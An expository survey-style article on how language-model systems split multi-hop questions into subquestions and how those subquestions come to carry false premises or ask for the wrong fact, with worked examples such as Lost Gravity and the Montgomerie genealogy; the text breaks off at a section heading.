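# Flawed subquestions written by language models in multi-step question answering

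## How language models split a question, and what makes a subquestion flawed

A multi-hop question is one whose answer requires combining two or more facts from separate places. An example is "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" Someone who does not already know the answer must find out which company manufactured Lost Gravity, a roller coaster, and then which country that company is in. Many systems built on language models answer such questions by splitting them. They use one request to the model to write smaller questions, called subquestions, further requests to answer these, and a last request to combine the answers. A subquestion is flawed if it assumes something false or asks for a fact that the original question does not need. A flawed subquestion can lead to a wrong final answer even if every later step is done correctly.

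Multi-hop questions come in several types. Zarrinkia, Srinivasan and Thomo (2026), in *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG*, describe the two that make up HotpotQA, a collection of test questions about Wikipedia articles. Bridge questions follow a chain of entities ("The director of film X was born in what city?"). Comparison questions compare the same attribute of two things ("Which film was released first, X or Y?"). The type affects how a system can split the question. According to *Generating Followup Questions for Interpretable Multi-hop Question Answering* (2020), the words of a comparison question are often enough to look up every fact. A bridge question describes the intermediate entity without naming it, so a system can't write the second subquestion in full until it has answered the first. Some chains are longer. Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposed Prompting*,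 work through an example with three hops: the state where the film Finding Dory is set (California), the country that adjoins that state (Mexico), and the length of that country's border with the United States (1,989 miles).

### The three steps

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) names the steps decomposition, subquestion-answering and recomposition. In decomposition, a language-model call named the decomposer writes the subquestions. In subquestion-answering, each subquestion goes to its own node, a language-model call that answers it, possibly with a search tool. Recomposition combines these answers into an answer to the original question. If a subquestion is still too hard, a system can split it again, which produces a decomposition tree.

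A call is a single exchange in which a program sends the model a text, called the prompt, and the model returns a continuation. Nothing carries over from one call to the next, so the program has to put everything a node should take into account, including the original question, into that node's prompt. Most of the methods below also put a few worked examples, usually called demonstrations, in the prompt for the model to imitate.

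The case for splitting questions is that language models can have trouble combining facts even when they know each one. Ofir Press and colleagues, who introduced the self-ask method in 2022, measured how often a model answered all the subquestions correctly but got the whole question wrong. They called this the compositionality gap. *Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (Plaat, Wong and colleagues, 2024) reports that the gap did not shrink as OpenAI's GPT-3 models grew, because the models improved faster at answering questions about single facts than at combining those facts. Zarrinkia and colleagues found the same difficulty in two of Meta's later Llama models. Their search system retrieved text containing the correct answer for 77% to 91% of questions, and 73% to 84% of the errors were on those questions. Prompting the smaller model to break each question into subquestions before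 answering raised its accuracy on one collection of questions from 31.4% to 52.6%.

### One question at a time, or the whole list first

In self-ask, the prompt contains demonstrations and the new question, and the model continues the text with a follow-up question, an answer to it, another follow-up, and so on until it writes the final answer. *RISE* (2025), a later method in the same style, uses the example "Are both the directors of Jaws and Casino Royale from the same country?" One follow-up is "Who directed Jaws?" and the next is "Where is Steven Spielberg from?", which depends on the answer before it. Because this is all one text, the original question remains in the model's context while it answers each follow-up.

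Plaat and colleagues describe a version in which a search engine, rather than the model, answers each follow-up question. The model then processes the result and writes the next follow-up. *Graph Neural Network Enhanced Retrieval for Question Answering of LLMs* (2024) gives a prompt of this sort that includes the retrieved passages. On two test collections, the paper repeats the question before the long passages because this improved performance. *MultiCube-RAG for Multi-hop Question Answering* (2026) also produces subquestions one at a time, but makes a separate call for each. The prompt contains the original question, the steps so far, and an instruction to write the next single-hop question and avoid attributive clauses. Such clauses are presumably banned because a phrase like "the company that built the ride" would add a second hop to a question that should have only one. Other descendants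 of this approach, according to *IterCOMP* (2026), interleave reasoning and retrieval with self-reflection so that the model can adjust its queries along the way.

Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, proposed having the model list all the subproblems in one call before solving any of them. The program then poses them in order, ending with the original problem. Each prompt contains demonstrations, the subproblems already solved and their solutions, and the next subproblem. In one demonstration, Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and the problem is how many they have together. The subproblems are how many apples Anna has and how many they have together. The solution to the first, 7, is used to solve the second, giving 12. For arithmetic of this kind, Zhou and colleagues combined listing and solving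 in a single prompt.

Writing the list of subquestions in advance suits problems whose form determines the split. Zhou and colleagues had a model join the last letters of twelve words. Least-to-most prompting reached 74.0% accuracy, against 31.8% for chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The decomposer only had to cut a list of words into longer and longer sublists, which it did with 100% accuracy. Most of the mistakes came later, when the model dropped or added a letter while joining. Khot and colleagues examined their own method's errors on a letter-joining task and also found none in the splitting. Questions about the world give a decomposer much less guidance. It has to assume which facts exist and how they connect, and if it writes its list in advance, it does so before it has any answers.

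### Decomposed prompting and the Lost Gravity example

Khot and colleagues count it against least-to-most prompting that the model must identify all the subproblems in one go. In their own method the decomposer writes a program line by line, with the earlier answers in its prompt. Each line names a handler and gives it a subquestion. An ordinary piece of software, the controller, takes the subquestion to the handler and brings the answer back. In their notation the program is a sequence

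((f₁, Q₁, A₁), …, (fₖ, Qₖ, Aₖ)),

where Qᵢ is a subquestion, fᵢ the handler that receives it, Aᵢ the answer that returns, and Aₖ the final answer. A handler can be a language model with demonstrations of its own, a search index, a calculator or another decomposer.

Later lines can refer to earlier answers by number. For example, to join the first letters of the words in "Jack Ryan", the first line asks for the words, the second asks for the first letter of #1, once for each word, and the last joins #2 with spaces. The controller replaces #1 with "Jack" and then with "Ryan" before passing each question to the letter handler. The decomposer can also write the earlier answer directly into the next subquestion. Khot and colleagues tried this on the letter task and got identical scores, but they caution that subquestions written this way may miss, repeat or reorder items in a list.

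Their demonstration for Lost Gravity has no references either. The decomposer receives the question "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" and writes the subquestion "Which company manufactured Lost Gravity?", addressed to a handler that searches and reads. The controller sends the handler this subquestion without the original question. The handler searches an index of Wikipedia text, finds the page on the roller coaster among others, and returns "Mack Rides" along with the page titles. The controller adds these to the decomposer's prompt and calls the decomposer again. The decomposer then writes "The company Mack Rides is from which country?", and the same handler finds the page on Mack Rides and returns "Germany".

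In the recomposition step, the decomposer sends the original question and the titles of all the pages found so far to a handler that reads several pages together. This handler answers "Germany" from the pages themselves, without receiving the previous step's answer, which was also "Germany". In this design, an intermediate answer influences the final answer through the next subquestion and the pages retrieved for it. Without the name Mack Rides, for example, the system would not have searched for the page on Mack Rides.

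### A fresh context for every subquestion

Factored decomposition, the method of Radhakrishnan and colleagues, deliberately isolates the context in which each subquestion is answered. The decomposer first writes a list of subquestions, some of which may refer to the answers of others. The program gives the model each subquestion that has no such references, in a separate prompt that contains neither the original question nor the other steps. The decomposer then uses the answers to rewrite the list, copying some subquestions, removing others, and filling in references where it now has the answer. These two stages alternate until the decomposer signals that it has enough information. In a final call, the model receives the original question with every subquestion and answer. For "Was the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore?" it receives two pairs, with the dates 1996 and 2004, and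 answers yes.

A subquestion that is answered in isolation has to be understandable without its original context. The researchers expanded their demonstrations partly because the model kept writing subquestions that weren't. The problem never completely went away, and the model sometimes repeated an unanswerable subquestion instead of fixing it.

The search agents of 2026 also use fresh contexts, but in more complex systems. Cai, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Think Big, Search Small*, built a deliberately simple one for their experiments. A main agent sends out subquestions in up to four rounds. For each subquestion, a sub-agent starts with a context containing only that subquestion, searches and reads for at most three turns, and returns a report with a short answer and a few snippets of evidence. A separate model then writes the final answer from the original question and the pairs of subquestion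 and report. It has no access to the main agent's reasoning or the retrieved pages.

Whether isolation helps accuracy seems to depend on what would otherwise fill the context. Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared factored decomposition with a version in which one text held the question, the subquestions and the answers. Accuracy was 81.8% with isolation and 85.6% with the shared text. Cai and colleagues compared their design with a single agent that did all the work in one context. Their design raised exact match, the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer after minor normalisation, by 4.5 to 8.6 points across six models. The results likely differ because the single agent's context filled up with retrieved passages, whereas the model in the earlier study answered subquestions from memory, so isolation kept little text out of its context.

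The designs differ most in how much of the original task the answering call has in view.

| Method | When the subquestions appear | What the answering call receives | What the last call receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-ask | One at a time | The whole text so far, with the original question | The same text |
| Least-to-most | All at once, before any answer | Solved subproblems and the next one | Solved subproblems and the original problem |
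| Decomposed prompting, with search | One at a time | The subquestion and pages found for it | The original question and all pages found |
| Factored decomposition | As a list, with revisions after each round of answers | The subquestion | The original question and all subquestions with answers |
| Search agent of Cai and colleagues | In up to four rounds | The subquestion and pages found for it | The original question and all subquestions with reports |

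### When a decomposition is valid

A decomposition is valid if, when every subquestion receives its correct answer, recomposition yields the correct answer to the original question. Write Q for the original question and A for its correct answer, q₁ to qₖ for the subquestions and a₁ to aₖ for their correct answers, and R for recomposition. The decomposition is valid when

R(Q; (q₁, a₁), …, (qₖ, aₖ)) = A.

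This does not count the nodes' mistakes. If the handler had named the wrong manufacturer for Lost Gravity, the final answer might well have been wrong, but the decomposition would have been just as valid.

The definition assumes that every subquestion has a correct answer. Without this assumption, a decomposition with even one subquestion that has no correct answer would pass by default, because the "when" clause could never be satisfied.

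The definition also assumes that recomposition works from the answers it receives, but a strong model at the last step may already have the answer from its training. To check for this, Cai and colleagues gave their 3,869 test questions to two candidate models without search. A DeepSeek model matched the reference answer on 36.65% of them and Qwen3-32B on 18.58%, so they used Qwen3-32B to write the final answers. With the DeepSeek model, a correct answer could have followed even a very bad list of subquestions, and the problem would not have been visible in the score.

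A question can be split validly even if some of the subquestions are redundant. One of Khot and colleagues' demonstrations identifies the same album twice, first through its place in John Lennon's life and then through a song on it. Both answers are "Walls and Bridges", so the repetition does no harm.

A decomposition that is valid for one question may be invalid for another of the same form. The Lost Gravity decomposition is sound, but it relies on an inference that no subquestion covers, that Mack Rides built the coaster in Germany because it is a German company. The inference leads to the right answer here. For an American company's phone that is assembled in China, the matching subquestions would both get true answers, but the conclusion would be false. The validity of a decomposition therefore depends on the particular question and the state of the world, and can't be determined from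 its form alone.

Faults are harder to locate in pipelines that write subquestions one at a time. Another demonstration by Khot and colleagues, written by hand for the decomposer to imitate, concerns the 2014 population of the city where Lake Wales Medical Center is located. The first subquestion asks for the city, but the recorded answer is "Polk County, Florida", so the next subquestion asks for the population of Polk County. By the criterion, the first answer is to blame, since a correct one would have led to a question about the right place. Yet the subquestion about Polk County, taken by itself, asks for the wrong number. The demonstration still ends with the right figure, 15,140, apparently because the handler retrieved the page on the city of Lake Wales and read the number from it, a second error that cancelled the first.

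### False-premise and misframed subquestions

A presupposition is something assumed in asking a question. "Which company manufactured Lost Gravity?" presupposes that some company did. Anyone who answers with a company's name, right or wrong, accepts this presupposition. The only way to dispute it is to say that no company manufactured Lost Gravity. Nearly every question has presuppositions, and they are harmless if true.

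A false-premise subquestion has a false presupposition, so no direct answer to it is correct. Suppose the decomposer had written "Which American company manufactured Lost Gravity?" A direct answer has to name an American company, but the manufacturer is German, so every direct answer is wrong. The right response is to say that the manufacturer was not American. This subquestion differs from the sound one only in the word "American", and nothing else in the sentence shows that it is flawed.

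A misframed subquestion is well formed and answerable, but its correct answer is not the one needed for the original question. An example would be "In what country does Lost Gravity stand?" This subquestion contains no false assumption, and a node with a search tool could answer it correctly. But the answer would be the country of the amusement park, which may not be the country where the coaster was built. If the two countries were the same, the final answer would be right only by luck.

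Cai and colleagues recorded a case of misframing in their own system, which was asked to name the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, 7th Earl of Eglinton. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as decomposer, the subquestions were who Hugh's father was and who the father's mother was, and the system correctly answered Margaret Montgomerie. With the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B as decomposer, the first subquestion was who Hugh's mother was, and the answer was Anne Livingstone. The next was who Anne's parents were, and the system ended with Helenor Hay, Hugh's maternal grandmother. The same small model did the searching in both runs, and each answer it gave to a subquestion was correct.

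Misframing can be much subtler than a wrong parent. The prompt that Cai and colleagues wrote for their main agent includes examples of bad subquestions, with reasons. In one example, the original question asks what agreement the country containing the island of Niulakita committed to. The country is Tuvalu, so the right next subquestion is "What agreement did Tuvalu commit to?" The prompt marks "What treaties has Tuvalu ratified?" as incorrect because ratifying a treaty and committing to an agreement are different relations, though many readers would accept the substitution.

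A decomposition can be invalid without containing a false-premise or misframed subquestion. It can leave out a hop, so that each subquestion is fine but together they do not suffice. A subquestion can also be too badly worded to answer, like "Where is he from?" in a prompt that mentions nobody. A node will often return no answer to such a subquestion, which lets the decomposer notice the gap, whereas false-premise and misframed subquestions tend to get answers.

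Recognising the two flaws takes different information. Someone who sees only "Which American company manufactured Lost Gravity?" could discover the error by looking up the manufacturer. But no amount of searching would show them what is wrong with "In what country does Lost Gravity stand?", because the fault lies in its relation to a question they have not seen. Context isolation (giving a node only its own subquestion) is therefore enough to explain why a node does not object to a misframed subquestion.

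Both flaws matter for the oversight of AI systems because researchers have looked to decomposition as a way for people to supervise answers they cannot judge as a whole. Radhakrishnan and colleagues note that a model's work becomes harder to verify as its tasks become harder, but that the process behind an answer is often easier to evaluate than the answer. They connect their method to the factored cognition hypothesis, which Andreas Stuhlmüller set out in 2018. It holds that people can break tasks into small, mostly independent subtasks. If it is right, a supervisor could check each subtask. Answering subquestions in isolation also reduces one source of error. When a user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 9.2 points under factored decomposition and by 21.3 under chain-of-thought prompting, since most of the prompts in the decomposition no longer contained the suggestion. But a supervisor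 who checked each answer in the Montgomerie case against the sources would have correctly approved Anne Livingstone as Hugh's mother. To catch the mistake, the supervisor would have had to compare the subquestion with the original question and notice that a paternal grandmother is the father's mother.

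## How false premises get into subquestions

A decomposer can write a subquestion with a false premise even when its prompt contains no false statement. It may turn a condition into a question that assumes the condition is met, write later subquestions before it has the earlier answers, or imitate demonstrations in which every premise is true. In other cases, the user's question contains the false premise and the decomposer copies it into a subquestion.

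### Turning a condition into a question

Suppose a user asks, "Did an American company manufacture Lost Gravity?" The correct answer is no. A decomposer might begin with the subquestion "Which American company manufactured Lost Gravity?" The word "which" adds a false presupposition that the user's question didn't contain, namely that an American company manufactured it.

Let C(x) mean that x meets a certain condition, in this case being an American company that manufactured the coaster. "Is there an x such that C(x)?" has two direct answers, yes and no, so it tests the condition. "Which x is such that C(x)?" has only names as direct answers, and it presupposes that

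∃x C(x),

meaning that at least one thing meets the condition. "Who is the x such that C(x)?" presupposes that exactly one does. Questions with "when" and "where" behave in the same way: "When did the company close?" presupposes that it closed. "How many" is safer because zero is an answer.

Splitting a question can also produce a stronger presupposition than the user's. In one demonstration by Khot and colleagues, the original question is "Who is the grandchild of Krishna Shah?", about a member of Nepal's royal family, which presupposes that he had one grandchild. The first subquestion, "Who is the child of Krishna Shah?", presupposes that he had one child. For a man with three children and one grandchild, only the subquestion's presupposition would be false. The handler returns one name, Rudra Shah, and the next subquestion leads to his son. If the handler had found three children, it would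 have had to choose one, and it might have chosen one who was childless.

Decomposers probably favour "which" and "who" questions because later subquestions in the chain need names, and a yes/no question returns only yes or no. Testing whether something exists before asking for its name therefore adds a call at every hop.

Roy Dipta and Ferraro (2025), in *If We May De-Presuppose*, found this problem in claim verification, where a system decides whether the evidence supports a statement. They gave a model the evidence and had it split each claim into questions. Some of the questions took part of the claim for granted, such as "Which Bollywood movie has won the Oscar in 1928?", when the first Oscars were in 1929. This happened even though the purpose of the task is to doubt the claim. They write that a model could in principle have avoided this but did not do so consistently, so they added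 a separate rewriting step. They noticed the problem by reading the questions and give no count, so it is unclear how common it is.

A yes/no question can still have presuppositions. "Did an American company manufacture Lost Gravity?" tests only whether the manufacturer was American, and it assumes that something called Lost Gravity exists. A decomposer that tried to test every presupposition would never get to the original question.

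### Planning ahead and asking step by step

Least-to-most prompting fixes the whole list of subquestions before any are answered, so the decomposer has to predict what sort of answers the early ones will get. The later subquestions presuppose that this prediction is correct.

Take the question "Did the director of Jaws outlive the director of Twenty Plus Two?" A natural list would be:

1. Who directed Jaws?
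2. Who directed Twenty Plus Two?
3. When did the director of Jaws die?
4. When did the director of Twenty Plus Two die?

The third subquestion adds the assumption that the director of Jaws is dead. The user's question doesn't require this, since a living person can have outlived someone. Joseph M. Newman, who directed Twenty Plus Two, died in 2006, and Steven Spielberg kept making films after that, so the answer to the user's question is yes. But the third subquestion has no correct direct answer while Spielberg is alive. The basic procedure doesn't revise the list of subquestions, so the program submits this one anyway.

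The experiments of Zhou and colleagues hardly expose this weakness. In their arithmetic problems and short-passage questions, the decomposer receives the text containing the facts along with the question, so it can look ahead to the answers while it writes the subquestions. A decomposer that plans a search has only the question and whatever it retained from training.

In self-ask and decomposed prompting, the model already has the name "Steven Spielberg" in its prompt when it writes the later subquestions. It may well use what it learned in training to leave out the question about his death and ask only when Newman died. But one of Khot and colleagues' demonstrations, about which of two films had the director who died later, includes subquestions about both dates of death. A decomposer that imitated it closely would ask when Spielberg died, even with his name in the prompt.

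Factored decomposition falls between the two designs because the decomposer can drop a subquestion from its list when an earlier answer shows that the subquestion's premise is false.

A decomposer that asks step by step may build on an earlier error, as it does in the Lake Wales demonstration when it asks about Polk County. Khot and colleagues also wrote a version of this demonstration in which the last handler spells out its reasoning. In that version, the hospital is in "the city of Polk County, Florida", and Polk County's population is 15,140. Polk County is not a city, and more than 600,000 people live there. The wrong answer has become a premise, and any further subquestion about "the city of Polk County" would repeat it.

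A fixed list can also carry a wrong answer forward, because the program inserts earlier answers into later subquestions, but the error may be easier to spot. If the list had contained "What was the 2014 population of the city #1?", the program would have produced "the city Polk County, Florida", which visibly calls a county a city. The step-by-step version wrote a fluent new sentence around the wrong answer that left out the word "city".

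The risk grows with the length of the chain in either design. If each answer is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and each subquestion depends on all the answers before it, then the chance that the kth subquestion rests on at least one wrong answer is

1 − (1 − e)ᵏ⁻¹.

With e = 0.1, this is 10% for the second subquestion and 27% for the fourth. Some wrong answers lead the model to ask about the wrong thing without making the next premise false, as in the question about Polk County's population.

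Decomposed prompting also keeps one element of planning ahead, because the controller repeats a single line for every item in a list. In a demonstration about invented films, the first subquestion returns the people born in 1910, and the next is "for which movies was #1 the producer", with each person in turn substituted for "#1". This works because both people on the list produced films. If one of them had produced none, the subquestion about that person would presuppose something false, although the answers here are lists, so an empty list could show that there were no films.

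Which design produces more false premises remains an open question. Khot and colleagues compared their method directly with least-to-most prompting on a letter-joining task, but every word has letters, so the subquestions had no premise to get wrong. On questions about the world, seeing the earlier answers should help as long as those answers are mostly right.

### What the example prompts demonstrate

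A decomposer given demonstrations learns from them what a subquestion looks like. Zhou and colleagues observed that this influence is strong. A prompt that showed models how to split arithmetic problems did not teach them to split a question like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" It therefore matters whether any demonstration checks a premise or finds that something does not exist.

Khot and colleagues wrote decompositions by hand for 20 training questions from each of three multi-hop collections, and their appendix prints five from each collection. None of these fifteen includes a subquestion that asks whether a premise is true, and none concludes that the thing asked about does not exist. The subquestions ask who, what, which, when, where or how many, and every one gets a definite answer. One decomposition ends in "no", but this answers the question of whether the directors of two films had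 the same nationality. Its subquestions assume that each film had a director and that each director had a nationality.

Some of the handwritten subquestions add presuppositions by leaving words out. One original question specifies the 1954 film Maddalena, but the subquestion asks "Who is the director of the film Maddalena?", which presupposes that only one film has that name. Another subquestion asks who directed "Twenty Plus", omitting the last word of the title Twenty Plus Two. In both cases the search found the right page and the chain reached the right answer, so the examples a decomposer imitates include careless wording that led to correct answers.

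Zhou and colleagues' prompts follow the same pattern. Sixteen of their demonstrations, on school arithmetic, American football reports and other short passages, contain no yes-or-no subquestions. One demonstration asks "What were all the scoreless quarters?" about a game with two scoreless quarters. Another asks how much older Rena is than Pam, in a problem where Rena is older.

One of the sixteen demonstrations appears to contain a false premise. Its passage gives income figures from the US Census Bureau's 2006–2010 American Community Survey, and the question is how many years the survey lasted. The demonstration splits this into when the survey started and when it ended. But the survey is ongoing, and 2006–2010 is just the period these figures cover. The original question already suggests that the survey is over, and the decomposition carries that premise into a separate subquestion, "When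 did the Census Bureaus American Community Survey end?"

A node that has the passage could give the expected answer, "2010", because the years in the passage are easily read as a beginning and an end. A node under context isolation would receive only the subquestion, which no longer contains the years, and the correct response would then be that the survey has not ended. A demonstration can therefore be harmless in the system it was written for and still teach a habit that causes errors in other systems.

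The demonstrations lack an example that ends in "no such thing" because people who build question collections mostly keep questions that have answers, and prompt writers pick their demonstrations from those collections. Neither Khot and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues tried adding such an example, so it is an inference that its absence makes decomposers less likely to check premises, though a reasonable one given how closely the models follow the form of their examples. Newer systems often rely on written instructions instead of demonstrations, so the missing example probably matters less for them.

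### Premises that come from the user

In the routes described so far, the decomposer introduces the false premise, but the premise can also come from the user's question. For example, "In which US state is the company that manufactured Lost Gravity based?" presupposes that the company is in the United States. A decomposer that reuses the user's wording might write "Which American company manufactured Lost Gravity?" and "In which US state is that company based?", which both contain the false premise. If separate nodes answer these subquestions, each has to detect the mistake independently, and if only one does, the decomposer receives conflicting reports.

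Users fairly often ask questions that contain false premises. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, read 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and judged that about 13% had a false presupposition. With a sample this size, the true share could plausibly be from 8% to 21%. They cite earlier estimates of 21% and 25% for other collections of natural questions, and they expect higher rates in fields such as medicine and law, where people asking for help know less.

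MultiHoax, a test collection from 2025, contains 700 multi-hop questions that have a false premise somewhere in the chain. Its creators took information from Wikipedia pages with the help of Anthropic's model Claude, then put together the questions and reviewed them carefully. The questions cover seven countries and ten subject categories. Each offers three closely related wrong answers and a fourth option, "I do not know", which is the only correct choice. The creators tested six models, some with open weights and some closed, and all of them fell short across every category and country.

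MultiHoax's design makes it hard to tell why a model succeeds, because a model may pick "I do not know" either because it detected the false premise or because it can't answer the question. A model that always picked this option would get a perfect score. Wang and colleagues left MultiHoax and several other collections out of their experiments because each lacked either questions with true premises or a list of the presuppositions. MultiHoax also gives the model the whole question, without using a decomposer to split it. Its results are therefore evidence that models have trouble with false premises inside a chain of reasoning, but they can't show whether splitting the question makes the trouble worse.

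In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on newer models with web search. For two weeks in February, they asked six commercial chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, questions based on the day's BBC News reports. In one variant, according to *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, they changed a single detail of the question, such as who did something or when, and added "insufficient information to answer" to the options.

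A multiple-choice option to decline reminds the model that it may do so. A node in a decomposition usually receives an open question with no options, so it gets no such reminder. Multiple-choice scores may therefore overstate how often a node would reject the same premise.

### Whether splitting exposes a false premise

Splitting a question can make a false premise easier to catch, depending on where the premise ends up after the split. A premise is easy to overlook in the middle of a long question, and a short question about one fact is easier to compare with a source.

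Decomposition works best when the premise gets its own subquestion. For example, Roy Dipta and Ferraro split the claim "San Jose is the biggest city in Texas" into whether San Jose is a city in Texas and, if so, whether it is the biggest. San Jose is in California, so the answer to the first subquestion is no and the second does not need an answer.

Splitting a question can also help without a deliberate check if an early subquestion is neutral. For the question about the US state, the decomposer could begin with "Which company manufactured Lost Gravity?" The node answers "Mack Rides". If the decomposer then receives this answer or the page it came from, it has enough information to detect that the company is German. If it wrote all its subquestions in advance, the next one would be "In which US state is Mack Rides based?" A search would quickly turn up Germany, but because the subquestion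 calls for a state, the node may give the location of a partner's or distributor's American office.

Sometimes the false premise doesn't appear in any subquestion. "How many years after Paramore did The Shins form?" assumes that Paramore formed first, but The Shins formed in 1996 and Paramore in 2004. The obvious subquestions ask when each band formed, and both get correct answers. Neither contains an error to flag, because only the original question states the order of the two dates. The last call could point out that The Shins formed first, or it could subtract one year from the other and report eight years.

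Even when a premise gets its own subquestion, that subquestion still has to be answered correctly. Wang and colleagues tested this step separately by giving models one presupposition at a time, already written out by people or templates, and asking whether it was true or false. The models did not have to find the presupposition themselves, so their task should have been easier than a decomposer's.

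The tests of Google's Gemini 3 Flash with web search used two datasets. Syn-QA² has simple facts from Wikidata, a public database, with some entities swapped to make false statements. Cancer-Myth has expert-checked questions about cancer.

| Set of presuppositions | False ones rejected | True ones accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Syn-QA² (300 false, 300 true) | 93.7% | 76.3% |
| Cancer-Myth (100 false, 116 true) | 96.0% | 31.0% |

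The model also rejected many true premises (right column), including more than two thirds of those about cancer, so small questions are harder to check than the left column alone would suggest. Without web search, it accepted 51% to 74% of the true premises on Syn-QA² and 13% to 33% on Cancer-Myth, depending on the passages it received and whether it reasoned first. On Cancer-Myth, it did worse in every setting when it reasoned first. Smaller open models accepted only 9% to 45% of the true premises on Syn-QA². Wang and colleagues conclude that the models tend to reject whatever they can't verify.

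These errors accumulate across a decomposer's subquestions. Suppose a sound three-hop question has one true premise per hop, and a separate node checks each premise with 76.3% accuracy, the level Gemini reached on Syn-QA² with web search. If the errors are independent, all three premises would pass about 44% of the time (0.763³). More than half of such questions would therefore trigger at least one false alarm, which the system would have to ignore or else abandon a good line of search.

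A rejection is also weaker evidence of a false premise than it seems when most premises are true. If 13 of every 100 premises were false, the same check would correctly reject about 12 of them and wrongly reject about 21 true ones. Since a question normally has several presuppositions and may be wrong about only one, the real share of false premises is likely below 13%, which would make rejections even less reliable.

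The difference between the two sets gives some support for splitting questions. Subquestions in multi-hop systems are often about single facts of the kind found in Wikidata, and Gemini did much better on those than on medical premises. A good split could therefore turn a premise that is hard to judge into one that a search can settle. However, the benefit depends on the node's task. When Wang and colleagues asked models to answer whole questions and did not mention false presuppositions, the models rarely rejected one. A node that receives "Which American company manufactured Lost Gravity?" is also asked for an answer, the name of a company, so the high rejection rates from the checking experiment do not apply to it.

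## How well-formed subquestions come to ask for the wrong thing

A subquestion with no false premises can still be misframed, such as one about where Lost Gravity stands instead of where it was manufactured. The original question's meaning can be lost in the relation between two things, in a condition that narrows the answer, in a word that depends on text the node does not have, in the number of steps, or in an earlier answer that the system inserts into the next subquestion.

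### Misread relations

Answering "Who is the grandchild of Dambar Shah?" takes two steps down a family tree. The first subquestion should be "Who was Dambar Shah's child?" (Krishna Shah), and the second should be "Who was Krishna Shah's child?" (Rudra Shah). A decomposer that reversed the relation would start with "Who was Dambar Shah's father?" This subquestion has no false premise, since Dambar Shah did have a father, but its correct answer is an ancestor instead of a descendant. *StressEval* (2026), which classifies language models' errors in order to write new test questions that provoke them, has a separate type for errors in which the model treats a relation as its inverse.

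Terms like "grandchild" are risky because each stands for a chain of two relations that the question doesn't spell out. The small decomposer that Cai and colleagues tested made a mistake on one such term, "paternal grandmother".

In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) looked for misreadings in the written reasoning of six models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller models trained on R1's output. They sampled 240 questions from three multi-hop collections (HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue) and labelled the 1,440 outputs by hand, then analysed the 1,080 that remained after they removed examples whose documents lacked the answer. Each model reasoned in a single text rather than sending subquestions to separate nodes, but its steps still show which facts it took the question to require, and a decomposer has to make the same judgement.

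The question "Who is Dambar Shah's grandchild?" is an example of an "inference" question, which leaves a connecting relation unstated. Inference questions were the hardest type. The weakest model, a distilled Qwen with 7 billion parameters, got only 10% of them right and misinterpreted 30%, by focusing on the wrong entity or setting itself the wrong task. On questions such as whether the directors of two films came from the same country, which have at least as many links but state each one, all six models took fully correct steps 94% to 100% of the time.

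### Dropped constraints

Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, used a question that compares the career home runs of two baseball players. One is the Major League player with the highest slugging percentage, a batting statistic, in 1954. The other is the first African American to play in the league. A correct subquestion is "Which MLB player had the highest slugging percentage in 1954?", whose answer is Willie Mays. Without "in 1954", the subquestion still looks fine, but it asks for the all-time record, which belongs to someone else.

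Leaving out "first" causes a different problem. "Which African American played in MLB?" has many correct answers, and the node has to return only one. It might well return Jackie Robinson, the right answer, because he is the most famous. A dropped constraint causes an error only when the node returns an answer that the constraint would have excluded, so a decomposer can routinely drop constraints and still score well on questions where the obvious answer satisfies them anyway.

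A decomposer can also keep most of a constraint's wording but change its meaning. *FineVerify* (2026) describes a case in which Google's Gemini 3 Flash had to split a long question about two authors, the second of whom had been nominated twice for a writing award in the 1990s. The model split this condition into two statements, that the author was nominated for a writing award in that decade and for "a second writing award" in the same decade. An author nominated twice for the same prize could then fail, while one nominated once for each of two prizes would pass. The correct version keeps the condition whole: "Was this author nominated twice for a writing award in the 1990s?"

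This case shows the limits of an otherwise sensible test. *Decomposition-Driven Multi-Table Retrieval and Reasoning for Numerical Question Answering* (2026) proposes that a decomposition should be complete. If I(q) is the set of concepts, entities and conditions in a question that are needed to answer it, then the subquestions q₁ to qₖ should satisfy

I(q) ⊆ I(q₁) ∪ … ∪ I(qₖ).

The paper reports that language models often fail this completeness test or a companion test, non-redundancy, which checks that the subquestions don't overlap. The completeness test would catch the missing "in 1954", but it could easily miss the split nomination, because the award, the decade and the idea of a second nomination all still appear in the list.

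Time expressions seem especially easy to get wrong. *ChronoQG* (2026) studies a related task, in which a model writes questions from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between entities. Its examples of failure include three questions that read fluently but differ from the intended ones. In the first, the model dropped a "before" condition, so the question allowed answers from the wrong period. In the second, it replaced "after Joan Lerma but before Adela Cortina" with a different condition about the same two people. In the third, it added a comparison of dates.

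A model sometimes recognises a constraint and then drops it. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu et al., 2026) prints the record of a search agent that was asked for the smallest cube number equal to the sum of two different positive cubes in two different ways. No such number exists, because Fermat's Last Theorem rules out any cube that is the sum of two positive cubes. Early in its reasoning, the agent considered 1729, which equals both 1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³, and correctly rejected it because it is not a cube, but it still gave 1729 as its final answer. Dropping the requirement that the number be a cube turned a question with a false premise into a well-known question that has an answer. Misframing can therefore hide a user's false premise from a node that receives the easier question, because that question no longer contains it.

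### Missing context

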